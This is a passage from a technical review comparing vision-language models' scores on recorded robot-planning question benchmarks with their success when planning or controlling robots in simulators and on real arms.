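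On 100 recorded errands, the team's own model needed correction on 44% of the steps, and PaLM-E, a larger Google model without RoboVQA training, on 81%. When the team repeated the comparison live, on ten errands in which a person steered the robot, the rates were 48% and 78%. For these two models, results on recordings predicted results in a real building. This agreement is less surprising given the human operator and how much the live scenes looked like the recordings. The only fully autonomous trial was an easy errand of five steps, two of which needed correction.

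The same model got 71% of RoboVQA's separate planning questions wrong, compared with 44% of the steps in the errands. The tests used different material, and some of the separate questions probably asked for all the remaining steps, which is harder. A developer who had only the 71% figure would have expected a much worse assistant.

The intervention rate does not show how errors accumulate when nobody corrects them. The recorded errands averaged 8.5 steps. If a planner gets each step right 56% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the errand, it finishes fewer than one errand in a hundred. At 76% it finishes about one in ten, and at 95% about two in three. Real planners can do better by noticing a mistake and trying again, or worse if one mistake makes the next more likely.

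Closed-loop tests in simulators include these effects. Yang, Zhang and colleagues ran 17 models as planners in two simulated household environments, ALFRED and Habitat, and also tested them on EgoPlan-Bench2. The table shows seven of the models, with scores in per cent.

| Model | EgoPlan-Bench2 | ALFRED | Habitat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.3 | 67.0 | 65.7 |
| GPT-4o | 41.8 | 56.3 | 59.0 |
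| RoboBrain 2.0 3B | 41.8 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| Vlaser-8B | 53.4 | 50.0 | 40.0 |
| InternVL3-8B (Vlaser's base) | 40.0 | 19.0 | 23.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29.7 | 10.0 | 18.3 |
| Cosmos-Reason1-7B | 26.9 | 4.0 | 5.3 |

Across all 17 models, scores on EgoPlan-Bench2 have a correlation of about 0.7 with scores in each simulator, with an interval of 0.37 to 0.89 for ALFRED. This is the best available evidence that models that are better at choosing the right next step in a recording also tend to plan better in a closed loop. Part of the correlation comes from five strong models. Two are versions of Vlaser, which trained on planning tasks in Habitat, and three are commercial models much larger than the rest. Among the other 12 models, the correlation with ALFRED is about 0.42, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few models.

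The exceptions matter when choosing a planner. GPT-4o and RoboBrain 2.0 3B have the same score on EgoPlan-Bench2, but GPT-4o completed more than half of the ALFRED tasks and RoboBrain completed none. Cosmos-Reason1-7B scored 11 points higher than its starting model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on NVIDIA's own benchmark, but completed fewer tasks in both simulators. Its practice at answering multiple-choice questions may again be part of the reason, but it would have the same trouble when planning for a robot.

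There is less evidence for models that judge whether a step worked, and Guardian's trials on a real robot arm suggest that scores from a broad set of recordings shouldn't be relied on.

### One scene, two instructions

A planner also has to change its choice when the user changes the instruction, but most benchmarks never test this because each clip comes with one goal. In *One Word, Different Action*, Liu, Yang and Lei (2026) vary only the instruction. They collected 85 situations with a real robot, listed the objects or actions available in each, and wrote many instructions for each. Some rewordings keep the task the same, such as "inspect everything except the second object" and "leave out the second object and inspect the rest". Others change it, as when "second" becomes "third".

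A model shows invariance if it gets both versions right when the task stays the same, and sensitivity if it gets both right when the task changes. Liu and colleagues tested four models, and all did better on invariance. GLM-5, the strongest, scored 96% on invariance and 84% on sensitivity. Qwen2.5-7B, the weakest on both measures, scored 66% and 47%. A model that tends to keep its first answer will do well on invariance for the wrong reason, so sensitivity is the more informative score.

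Combining conditions caused further errors. GLM-5 correctly answered 99% of the instructions that had a single condition. When it had solved each condition separately, it still failed about 18% of the tasks that combined them, such as a task to choose exactly two objects while leaving out a third.

The situations come from a real robot, but no robot carried out the choices, and the four models read descriptions instead of seeing the scene. The benchmark therefore tests how well models read instructions. The policies in BeTTER made the corresponding mistake when acting. After GR00T-N1.6 had learned to reach down for a red object, it grasped the correct object in only 5% of attempts when the red object was at the top. Researchers could connect test answers with robot behaviour by giving vision-language models the pictures from Liu and colleagues' 85 situations and then letting the robot act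 on their answers.

### What a question about a recording leaves out

A model's answers don't change the recording it is tested on, but a robot's wrong step changes the scene, often into one that no demonstrator produced, and the planner has to continue from there.

In the BeTTER team's trials on a real SO-101 arm, a policy told to put all the fruit, a lemon and a mangosteen, in a basket could do so from the usual start but coped badly with unusual ones. When the lemon was already in the basket, the arm often froze instead of picking up the mangosteen. The team attributes this to a mismatch between the picture, which showed a half-finished job, and the arm's resting position, which matched the start of one. When the lemon was on the table and the mangosteen was missing, the policy packed the lemon and then grasped at the empty place where the mangosteen usually lay. A next-action question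 about either picture would be easy, but a correct answer would not show that the same model, turned into a policy, could recover.

The scores also don't measure response time. A model can take any amount of time over a recorded clip, but a robot has to wait for its planner, and the scene may change in the meantime. Sermanet and colleagues couldn't use the largest PaLM-E in their live trials because it took 30 seconds to answer, so they used a version about a fiftieth of the size. A benchmark could easily report the time per answer beside the score.

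The answer options also never specify force. "Push the plug into the socket" may be the correct next step, but a robot that pushes too gently fails and one that pushes too hard breaks something. This omission matters a great deal when choosing a base model for the policy that moves the robot, but less when choosing a planner if the policy below it controls force well.

Finally, the question writer decides what the model sees, while a robot often has to act to get information. For example, a robot sent to fetch a mug from one of three closed cupboards has to open them until it finds the mug. The demonstrator in a recording usually knew where the mug was, so a model that would have searched the cupboards in a sensible order can be marked wrong for not naming the right one first.

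### General models at the controls

The robot tests that researchers use to validate question scores are also becoming outdated. In *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?*, Yang, Goh and colleagues (2026) used 395,092 attempts to put 44 policies and 212 test cases from four simulated benchmarks on one scale. They linked the benchmarks through policies tested on more than one. On this scale, a policy's odds of success equal its capability divided by the task's difficulty. To check the scale, they hid all of a policy's results on one benchmark and predicted its average score there from the other benchmarks. The predictions were off by 6.8 points on average, compared with 11.9 for a guess based on the other policies' average.

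By one measure, a benchmark is saturated when the best policy can expect to score at least 50% on nine tasks in ten. Libero, SimplerEnv and RoboTwin 2.0 are saturated, while RoboDojo, released in July 2026, is not. The policies in *VLM4VLA* and *Vlaser* were far from the top on these tests, so their scores could still vary. But the results come from small models on tasks that the best policies of late 2026 can mostly do, and different abilities may limit policies on harder tasks.

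Robot behaviour also can't be measured by a single number. OpenVLA-OFT, a policy tuned for Libero, succeeds in 97% of attempts there but ranks 38th of the 44 in general capability. A question score that perfectly predicted Libero results would have ranked it near the top.

The most direct test of what general models can do is to let them control the robot. Three of the 44 entries are language models that received no robot training and controlled the simulated arms through a fixed software interface. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, ranks 39th. GPT-6 Astra, released five months later and tested with the same interface, ranks sixth, ahead of most purpose-built policies. Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, scored 65% on RoboDojo, where the best trained policy scored 42%. Both scores include partial credit for unfinished tasks. These models make the distinction between a planner and a policy much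 less clear, because they answer in text but also decide the robot's movements.

The language models' strengths partly match what question tests measure. Compared with the scale's predictions, they scored 12 points higher on open-ended tasks and 4 points higher on tasks that need memory, but 7 points lower on precise tasks. They also scored 9 points lower on long tasks, which is surprising if they plan well. Small movement errors may build up over many steps, or the models may lose track of what they have done. Yang, Goh and colleagues caution that three models on one benchmark are too few for a firm conclusion.

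GPT-6 Astra also has the highest EgoPlan-Bench score among the models compared on that test in November 2026. General models have improved at both answering questions and controlling robots over the same period, so scores on both would rise together even if neither ability depended on the other. For a better comparison, a developer could use the common interface to run a dozen general models on RoboDojo, ask each one about task completion, possible actions and the next step in the same scenes, and check whether the questions it gets wrong are about the tasks it fails.
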